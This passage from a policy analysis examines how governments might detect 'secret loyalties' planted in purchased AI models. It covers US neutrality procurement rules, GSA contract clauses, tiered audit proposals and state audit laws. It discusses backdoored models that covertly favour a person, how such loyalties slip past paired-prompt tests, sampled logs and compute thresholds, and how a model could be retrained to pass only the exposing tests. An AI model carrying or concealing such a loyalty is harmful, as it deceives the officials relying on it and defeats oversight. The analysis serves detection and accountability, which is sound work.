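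Forethought recommends building some of that resistance into AI systems used for research, so that they refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. It also recommends security measures that work even against a company's senior executives, who could otherwise use a copy of the model without its safeguards.

An AI system that refuses reliably could obstruct a plotter better than a nervous employee would, because it has no career to protect and every copy follows the same rule. But the copies' refusals are not independent. If the plotter finds a way to persuade one copy, the same approach will probably work on the rest. He can also practise on a private copy that reports to no one, whereas every employee he fails to persuade knows what he asked for.

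Automated work could also leave better evidence. Volkswagen's head of engine development told his staff at a meeting not to get caught, and prosecutors could establish this only because others had been in the room. Someone plotting with an AI system has to give it instructions in words that a computer can store. Whether anyone else reads them depends on who controls the logs. A chief executive who can order an AI system's loyalty may also be able to delete the record of that order, unless a copy is kept somewhere she cannot reach.

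## The US requirement that purchased language models be politically neutral

Neither the US attestation form nor FedRAMP covers whom a product favours. President Trump's July 2025 order comes closer, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. He was worried about "woke" AI rather than models that secretly serve someone's interests, but the order still restricts what a model may favour.

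### From two principles to one duty

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and indicates uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

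The neutrality principle allows developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers only if the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. Sellers can be transparent about such judgements by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. A seller that openly declares a slant may therefore comply, while one that hides the same slant does not. Because a secret loyalty also depends on concealment, the order's logic fits it better than the order's title suggests.

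OMB director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to tell agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). The memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still look into the open-source models before using them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

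GSA wrote three versions of its contract clause. The first draft, in March 2026, banned foreign AI components outright, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The June draft put both of the order's principles into the contract and prohibited contractors from introducing ideological bias through training data, system prompts or other means. GSA dropped most of these terms after receiving more than 75 comments. The final clause, issued on 28 September, requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

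The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's ordinary purchasing regulations and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing government contracts, on 6 November. The formal rule will follow another round of public comment.

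The order still directs agencies to write both principles into their contracts, but GSA's clause no longer spells out the neutrality principle. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore need to add its own neutrality term.

### What the seller must hand over

OMB gives agencies a short list of documents that they must request for every purchase and a longer list of optional ones.

| Status under the memorandum | Material |
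|---|---|
| Agencies must request it | The policy on acceptable uses; a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores; user guides; a way for users to complain about biased answers |
| Agencies may request it | Training steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; the kinds of output that filters block; the results and methods of the seller's own bias tests; training done abroad; changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator |
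| Agencies should avoid demanding it where practicable | The model's weights and other sensitive technical data |
| Neither list mentions it | The training data itself; records of who changed it and why |

The optional list only gives examples, so an agency could ask to see training data. The words "where practicable" also let it ask for weights, perhaps if it had a serious suspicion that it could not settle any other way. But a seller that refuses can point to OMB's advice. GSA's June draft also let sellers leave trade secrets out of the documentation they had to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

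Agencies often buy through a reseller, or buy a product built on another company's model. Vought accepts that the information agencies get then depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate. GSA's clause holds the contractor responsible for a model it did not make, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, and the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. But the contractor only has to pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this limit, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

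That is a sensible way to protect data, but it leaves much the same gap as the attestation form did. If a developer licenses its model to a contractor that runs it on the contractor's own computers, the developer may never handle a government document, and the clause might then place no duties on the developer.

GSA added some duties that apply once a model is in use. If the model searches for documents or works in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This could expose crude favouritism, such as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views. But a model that had learned in training to favour Musk could do so without searching for his views, and the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

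### The rule and the five questions

The five questions about whether a requirement binds have mixed answers for this one. The first is whether the seller's claim is specific enough to be false. A claim of "reasonable efforts" hardly is, since a company could point to one staff training session and one internal test. A seller's bias-test results are much more specific, because someone else can repeat the test, but agencies do not have to ask for them. The clause also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request, a direct question to which a false answer could be powerful evidence later. It has no equivalent question about requests from a domestic company, a politician or the seller's own chief executive.

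A checker can often detect an open political slant from documents and ordinary questioning. Under GSA's clause, the government may also run automated black-box tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The June draft provided for unannounced tests on undisclosed questions, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. This would make it harder for a seller to prepare for the test the way Volkswagen prepared for the published driving schedule. But neither the order nor the memorandum sets a testing schedule, and an agency could comply with both without ever running a test.

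The checker's incentives are the rule's weakest point. The seller designs, runs and reports the bias tests in OMB's optional list. In Gujarat, the polluting plants at least had to hire an outsider to check them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for allowing sellers to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Government testers would not depend on the seller for their pay, though they might depend on the suspected beneficiary of the bias.

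On paper, the government has strong powers to withdraw, but it may have to pay much of the cost of removing a model. OMB tells agencies to mark the relevant terms as "material", which helps them terminate the contract if a seller refuses to correct a breach. GSA's clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. Under the executive order, a seller that has had a reasonable time to fix a breach and still loses the contract for it pays the cost of removing its model. GSA capped this payment at 25 percent of the affected order. If a department placed a $10 million order and then had to spend $6 million removing the model, the seller would owe at most $2.5 million. The department would pay the rest and still need a replacement.

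The clause partly covers later versions of a model. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias or weakens the model's safeguards. But it can only report what it notices, so the engineer's change to the transport ministry's assistant, which he logged as routine maintenance, would not prompt a notice. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but only once they have actual knowledge of them, so a seller that never tests for favouritism has nothing to report.

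### A slanted model and a loyal one

Suppose a US transport department is choosing between two drafting assistants. One plainly favours one political party's transport policies. The other treats parties and policies evenly but covertly protects the interests of the woman who owns a railway operator. The table shows which checks would distinguish each from a sound model.

| Check | Assistant with a party slant | Assistant loyal to the railway owner |
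|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy and user guides | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| System prompt | Reveals the slant if the seller wrote it there | Reveals the loyalty only if the seller wrote it there |
| The seller's tests on political topics | Probably reveal the slant | Reveal nothing |
| The government's own tests | Probably reveal the slant | Reveal the loyalty only if the questions affect her interests |
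| Complaints from staff | Likely, because the slant keeps appearing | Unlikely, because each briefing looks reasonable |
| Training data and change records, which the rule does not require | Could show who caused the slant and whether they meant to | The best chance of finding the loyalty |

The party slant is easy to measure. Vought gives the example of testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. The department could write 400 pairs of requests that differ only in which party proposed a policy, and have a grader decide which party was treated better in each pair. A neutral model would favour each party in about 200 pairs, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 20. An assistant that favoured one party 60 percent of the time would favour it in about 240 pairs, so the department could detect the slant without knowing who had caused it.

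The same 400 pairs would not reveal the other assistant's loyalty, because none of them concerns the railway owner. Checking a random sample of 400 of the department's real requests would not help much either. If her interests come up in one request in 1,000, the sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including even one such request, and a single favourable answer proves nothing. The department would have to check about 100,000 requests to find 100 relevant ones.

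If the department suspects the right person, the test is simple. It could write 100 pairs of requests that swap her company with a rival. If the assistant favoured her company in 80 pairs, the bias would be easy to detect, because a neutral model would have less than a 0.2 percent chance of favouring it in even 65.

A department that does not suspect the model of favouring anyone in particular could list everyone who stands to gain from its decisions and test each name. Testing 500 people and companies would take 50,000 pairs of requests. With that many names, even a neutral model would probably appear to favour about one of them by chance, so the department would have to retest every name that stood out with new requests. Automated tests make this feasible, and GSA's clause seems broad enough to allow it. The search would still miss any beneficiary not on the list.

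A high score would not prove that anyone had planted a loyalty. The assistant might favor the owner's company because its training data included reports that the company's trains run on time, and swapping names in a request does not remove that influence. Running the same pairs on other sellers' models would help. If they all favor the company, its reputation may be the cause, but if only one does, the department has a reason to ask that model's seller for its training records.

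The department might also struggle to show that the loyal assistant broke the contract. Favouring a railway owner is neither partisan nor obviously ideological, so the order's neutrality principle might not apply, as it clearly would if the assistant favoured a politician. The truth-seeking principle requires objectivity, but a briefing can contain only true statements and still favour the owner through what it puts first and what it omits. Under GSA's final clause, an honest seller deceived by its engineer could argue that it had made reasonable efforts, but a chief executive who had ordered the loyalty could not, and any false answers she gave the department would be evidence against her.

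A contract term aimed at secret loyalties would have to cover undisclosed favouritism towards any person, company or state. The department would also need to choose which names to use in the tests, keep them from the seller, and have access to training records when a result looked suspicious.

### The case for asking little

A government that demanded weights and training data from every seller might find few willing to sell. Each extra copy of the weights would also be another target for thieves. Trump's order directs OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to leave sellers room for different approaches. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) objects to the burden of even the modest documentation in the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that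 Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and that its "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points of dispute.

These are the views of companies that want fewer duties, and they do not show how many sellers would have left. OMB's minimum list probably adds very little work for a large AI company, because such companies commonly write these documents anyway. For the same reason, the government learns little from the list that a member of the public could not find out.

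The stronger argument for a light rule is that modest duties are easier to enforce. A seller could dispute for years whether its model is neutral, but a contracting officer can quickly check whether it delivered its test results by the agreed date. The results also add to the evidence trail. This argument applies only to agencies that ask for more than OMB's minimum, which includes no bias tests beyond whatever the seller puts in its model card.

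The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA for clearer principles and a defined period for sellers to fix a breach before termination. Such a period is reasonable for a party slant, because the agency can repeat its test and see whether the slant is gone. A clean second test is much less reassuring for a secret loyalty, because the seller may have trained the model to behave well on the kind of request that exposed the loyalty instead of removing it.

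### Whose idea of neutrality?

Critics doubt that anyone can verify neutrality. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is easy to check against the historical record. Text is often harder to check. The order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If an official asks for a summary of research on hiring discrimination, an accurate one would probably have to mention both concepts, because researchers use them. Graders could disagree over whether to pass the summary for reporting the evidence or fail it for including the concepts.

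The buyer may also impose a slant of its own. The order names only one ideology, and all three of its examples of biased models concern race or gender and come from the same side of American politics. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, and GSA later removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from its clause. Both changes make the rule more even-handed, but the government may still test for any "other factors" it chooses and suspend a model whenever it likes. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly been removed, but the government can still request documents and test methods relating to them, and critics are concerned about vague terms and the buyer's own slant.

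A company that depends on government contracts could respond to this pressure, even without an explicit order, by quietly training its model to give answers that please the administration in office. If it concealed this, a rule meant to secure neutrality would have encouraged a secret loyalty to that administration. The government's own tests would be unlikely to expose it, since the officials running them would see the answers their superiors wanted. This is one reason some proposals would place an evaluator outside the executive branch.

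### The record so far

In early 2026 the US government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over which uses the company would permit, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). This is the best-known break between the government and an AI supplier, and it shows that the government was willing, at least then, to give up a leading supplier whose models many staff already used. Because the dispute was about permitted uses rather than bias, it is weak evidence of how agencies would respond to a failed neutrality test.

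There has hardly been time for cases to arise under GSA's clause. In late October 2026, lawyers were still advising contractors on how to rewrite their supplier agreements to comply with it. Cases under the order and memorandum could also be hard for outsiders to find, because neither document requires agencies to publish test results, complaints or terminations. An agency that found a political slant in a model could have the seller correct it privately, and other agencies using the same model might never hear about it.

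## Proposals for stronger AI audits

The US neutrality rule lets agencies test the models they buy but leaves most of the testing to sellers. Proposals and laws from 2026 would give outside auditors a larger role. They differ on who chooses the auditors, how much access the auditors get inside a company, and what happens when the auditors find a problem.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme. It covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Every audit report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because two audits that both find no problems can deserve very different amounts of trust. The level depends on how long the auditor had, what she could examine and how much she accepted from the company without checking. Each level includes all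 the access given at lower levels.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | Deception it should withstand | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | None. The auditor largely believes the company | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; records of decisions; staff across the company | Cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
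| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; the training data; any system, process or decision | Most concealment, but not wide collusion or sabotaged monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the hardware itself; facilities, at short notice | Determined cheating by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

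In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and had carried out early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggested that AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

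Auditors examine more of the company at higher levels, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead a buyer about another. A developer may run a public chatbot alongside research models, partner previews and versions adapted for particular customers. If the auditor examined the public chatbot and the transport ministry bought an adapted version, a clean report is weak evidence about the ministry's drafting assistant. Even an unchanged model can behave differently once the seller rewrites its system prompt or connects it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change.

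### What each level could do about a planted loyalty

At AAL-1, the auditor would receive the seller's attestations about its training but could do little to check them. She would find the engineer's loyalty only if she happened to ask about railway contracts and compared the rival operators.

An AAL-2 auditor could read samples of the training logs and data. If the seller logged 1,000 changes in a year and she read 50 at random, she would have a 5 percent chance of picking the engineer's change. She would then still have to realize that its description, "routine maintenance", was misleading. Brundage and colleagues state that auditors at this level assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The ministry's seller is honest, but its engineer still misleads the auditor.

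AAL-3 would give auditors access to the full training data and the model's internals. It also relies on compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power to find undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level is that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. That would help against a company that secretly trains a whole new model. But a planted loyalty may take very little training, since 250 documents were enough for a backdoor in the Anthropic experiments, and a run that small could fall below the threshold. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch relatively small hidden runs. The engineer, however, didn't hide his run but gave it a false description.

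The levels describe what an auditor can see, and the claims about what she would catch are expectations that have not been measured. In the experiments with planted objectives, auditors with deep access still missed many of them. A ministry that reads "AAL-3" on a report learns that the seller would have had trouble keeping evidence from the auditor, but not how likely she was to recognise it. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

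Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A loyalty built into a company's AI on its own leaders' orders fits these categories awkwardly, because the behaviour is intended and nobody has breached the company's security. A buyer worried about such a loyalty would have to name it in the contract.

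### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as barring the audited company from paying the auditor. At lower levels the company may pay, under safeguards such as public disclosure of financial ties and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. They discuss other sources of funding but recommend no particular arrangement, because they found little evidence on which works best.

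The options they list include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This argument is persuasive for accidents and data breaches but much less so for a secret loyalty. If the loyalty stays hidden, nobody files a claim, so an insurer has little reason to pay for a search that can only lead to one. A regulator's fund is closer to the central pool in Gujarat, where auditors became far more truthful.

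They also propose a body that would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation for serious failures. It would be modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. They wanted progress on new ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, but the two states that passed laws on AI audits that year both let the audited company pay.

### When the buyer may be the plotter

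These proposals assume that the government wants to know the truth, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that sometimes it won't. The main bodies able to test advanced models for the US government all belong to the executive branch: the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testers. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but if it favoured the president or another senior official, they would be reporting on the people they work for.

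Those same officials have much influence over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for chips, the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases, and security approvals determine which products agencies may buy. The foundation also worries that companies might slant their models to please these officials even if no one explicitly asks them to.

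The foundation cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The episode is evidence that officials will pressure private companies, but it is weaker evidence about secret loyalties. One employee can remove a post in seconds, while secretly training a model to favour an official requires a lasting conspiracy. Companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did over permitted uses in early 2026, though it lost its federal business as a result.

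The foundation also argues that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government check a model also lets it shape one. Even simple questioning can do this if the developer changes the model in response to the results. Suppose an agency marks down answers that criticise the administration, and the developer retrains the model and resubmits it. After several rounds, the model has learned to give answers the officials testing it like, though nobody planned to make it loyal. Deeper access allows more direct influence. An auditor at the higher levels may need to retrain a copy of the model to uncover hidden behaviour, and someone with a copy and the means to retrain it could also produce a loyal version. A plotter inside the government would also learn which questions the testers ask and which they miss.

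Some of this danger is avoidable. Testers could work on a copy of the model that is never put back into use, and a checksum could confirm that the delivered model had not changed. If the agency later published its old questions and how it scored the answers, outsiders could see what it had rewarded. These steps would not make testers less reluctant to report on their superiors, which is why the foundation wants a different evaluator.

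### Would an evaluator under Congress work?

The foundation proposes that Congress give the job to the Government Accountability Office or to a new body with similar protection from the executive. In another version of the article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional advisory agency that closed in 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

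Lack of skill is the easiest of GAO's problems to solve with money. GAO has long audited agencies' security, but checking whether an agency reads its suppliers' reports is very different from searching a model for a hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest employers, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Congress would have to fund something similar or hire outside specialists, and FedRAMP's trouble recruiting 15 engineers suggests that federal hiring rules could slow the effort.

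Getting access to the models is harder. The foundation says that researchers could start immediately with commercial models, because congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. That would give them only black-box access, and agencies may run versions that the public never sees. To examine weights and training data, the evaluator would need a law that compels companies to provide them. It would also need staff with security clearances and a right to access classified systems. A loyal model could do the most damage in those systems, and the executive branch has the strongest grounds for refusing access to them. The proposal mentions statutory authority but does not work through these disputes over access.

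The evaluator would also not be fully independent. The president appoints the head of GAO with the Senate's consent, though for a fifteen-year term that only Congress can cut short. A Congress controlled by the president's party might ignore an unwelcome finding. Members of Congress could also benefit from a loyal model, and an evaluator that depends on them for its budget would then face the same conflict that the foundation sees in the executive branch.

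| Who might benefit from the loyalty | Executive-branch testers | Evaluator under Congress | Auditor hired by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Strong reason to report it | Strong reason to report it | Some reason, but may fear losing the client |
| The seller's chief executive | Strong reason | Strong reason | Weak reason, since she is the client |
| The president or a senior official | Weak reason | Strong reason, unless Congress wants to protect him | Weak reason if the client depends on federal contracts |
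| A leader of the majority in Congress | Some reason, especially if he is a rival | Weak reason | Some reason |

The proposal is more convincing as an addition to executive testing than as a replacement, because the evaluators have different weaknesses. With both in place, a plotter in either branch would have to worry about testers who answer to the other. Both sets of testers could still miss the same well-hidden loyalty, but they would be unlikely to have the same reason for keeping quiet about one they found.

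### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already required these developers to publish their safety plans, but not to have anyone check them.

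The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have a third party audit its compliance every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. But the company can still hire a different auditor the following year, which gives the auditor the same incentive that distorted ordinary audits in Gujarat.

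The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. This passage of the Act does not mention model weights or training data, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that the audit required them. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

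Her signed report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted version, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted report, even if they ask for more. The company decides what to redact, but must justify each redaction on permitted grounds such as trade secrets or public safety. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could later seek it.

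An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own. The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, makes false statements or breaks its own framework, and the auditor's findings could help prove that it broke the framework. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

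Most secret loyalties would fall outside the audit. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A few slanted railway briefings would not meet that definition. A more relevant clause requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff. An auditor who took this clause seriously might ask how anyone would notice a falsely labelled training run. But she could instead accept a list of approved employees, which includes the engineer.

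The whistleblower rules may be more useful than the audit. A company must not punish employees who handle critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation of the Act or a serious danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to report internally. At Volkswagen, engineers raised their objections with managers who wanted the fraud to continue. Under these rules, a worried employee could report to someone else. However, these particular protections cover only safety staff, and they don't cover favouritism that is legal under the Act.

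### California approves auditors but requires no audit

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending these auditors over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records.

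SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. A developer that wants an audit chooses one and may pay it market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The bill gives the auditor no right of access, so what it can see depends on its contract with the developer. The developer does not have to publish a bad report or send it to the state. Designated organisations must report to the state each year, but these reports cover their own methods, funding and governance.

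The incentive to have an audit comes from the courts. When someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can therefore cite its audit in its defence, and the injured person can argue that the audit was shallow. Many injured people could use the audit report in court, but a rival railway operator that loses contracts because of a hidden bias would first have to discover that it had been harmed.

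The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier draft, describes a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors and estimates the cost to the state at $5 million to $10 million a year. A registry can help remove bad auditors if someone investigates complaints, but buyers seldom know enough about an audit to file one.

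### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore a bad audit report or stop commissioning audits without breaking any law.

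Two of these companies had already made a more unusual promise, to let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to do this and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who are present while a model is in training could ask about an odd change in the week it happens, when colleagues still remember it and the data still exists, whereas an auditor who arrives a year later has only the log. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the company can ask the evaluators to leave.

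| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, under the developer's security rules | Publication with redactions; possible use as evidence by the attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit; the state designates or registers auditors | Under SB 813, whatever the contract allows | Under SB 813, no automatic consequence; possible use in a lawsuit |
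| White House accord | Not fixed by any law | Not fixed by any law | No legal consequence |
| Embedded evaluators | Not fixed by any law | What the company lets them see | No legal consequence from the pledge itself |

As of December 2026, none of these arrangements has forced a developer to undergo an audit. The Illinois duty takes effect in a year, and how companies can meet it could change before then. The Act lets a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if one exists and requires independent audits that are at least as strict. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

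### Cost, and matching checks to risk

Companies object that audits are expensive, and the history of defence contracting partly supports them. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the Pentagon's long search for a workable way to check its suppliers' cybersecurity. At first the Pentagon let suppliers certify themselves. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had neglected many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

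After that audit, the Pentagon proposed that outside assessors inspect most suppliers before it awarded contracts. Following protests about the burden, it cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It estimated that a self-assessment cost a supplier about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. For 80,000 companies, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, after the Pentagon had scaled back its plan, 70 percent claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum.

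Schoemaker concludes that the government should use risk categories to decide which AI systems need an audit. He criticises rules that treat an AI-guided sorting arm on an assembly line the same as a missile's guidance system. He would use private auditors to make up for the government's lack of experts, but leave the final decision to officials. He considered FedRAMP a successful example of this division of labour. Seven months later, FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts. If officials can no longer realistically refuse approval, the final decision is theirs only in name.

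A simple calculation shows why matching checks to risk makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a model has been tampered with, *d* the chance that an audit would detect it, *H* the harm that detection would prevent and *A* the cost of the audit. Ignoring deterrence, false alarms and any other faults the audit finds, it is worth its cost when the expected harm it prevents, *pdH*, is greater than *A*.

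Suppose the chance of tampering is 2 percent. An audit that costs $1 million and detects half of all cases is worthwhile if tampering would cause more than $100 million in harm. A $450,000 audit that detects only a tenth of cases is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $225 million. The detection rates are invented, but they show that the cheaper audit can be the worse bargain. Neither audit would make sense for an assistant that could at most misdirect a $20 million railway contract, and the ministry would do better to run its own paired requests.

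A government assessing a language model's risk should consider how many officials rely on it as well as its most dangerous single use. A model that drafts memos in every department is an attractive target for a plotter, especially if nobody audits it, but a government that sorted systems by task would probably rank it as low risk. Wide use also makes the audit cheaper for each buyer. If 100 agencies share the $1 million cost of an audit, each pays $10,000, less than a defence supplier spends on assessing itself. Each agency would still need to check its own adapted version.

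### Trade secrets, scarce auditors and small sellers

Developers have secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies, and every auditor with a copy of a model's weights is another possible source of a leak. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers in "clean rooms", isolated spaces where a few named people can examine material without taking it away. Software can also let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the tests. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

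These protections can be too strict. Illinois lets a company restrict its auditor's notes and copies, but Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor with similar access to be able to repeat the main steps. If the first auditor cannot record which training files she opened, nobody can check her work later, and investigators lose some of the evidence. The company could keep her notes in a sealed file on its premises, with a copy held by the state or a court, so that neither a thief nor an executive hiding wrongdoing could easily get to them.

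The shortage of auditors limits how quickly governments can require stronger audits. Two of the best-known assessors are small: METR has roughly 20 to 50 employees and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. An AAL-3 audit would occupy a lead auditor and many subcontractors for years. Many qualified people also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting former employees of AI companies help with narrow technical tasks without leading an audit. They think there are enough people for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not to give every developer a high-level audit now. If governments require audits faster than the profession can grow, they may get hurried, identical reports like those Delve's critics describe. The Illinois threshold reduces this risk because only a few very large developers are likely to meet it.

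Audits also favour large sellers. If an audit costs $1 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million spends 10 percent. Exempting small companies, as Illinois does, removes this burden but leaves a gap, because a small seller can plant a loyalty in a large developer's audited model while adapting it. Instead of being exempt, the small seller could rely on the developer's audit for the original model and pay only for a check of its own changes, which should cost much less.

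If the government paid for the audits, small sellers would not have to fund their own, and auditors would not have to please the sellers they audit. Schoemaker puts US government spending on AI contracts at $3.3 billion in 2022. A levy of half a percent on that spending would have raised $16.5 million, enough for about 16 audits at $1 million each. Sellers would probably pass some of the levy on in their prices, so the government would pay part of it, but it would also gain the right to choose the auditor. If the suspected beneficiary is an official, someone outside the executive branch would have to choose the auditor.
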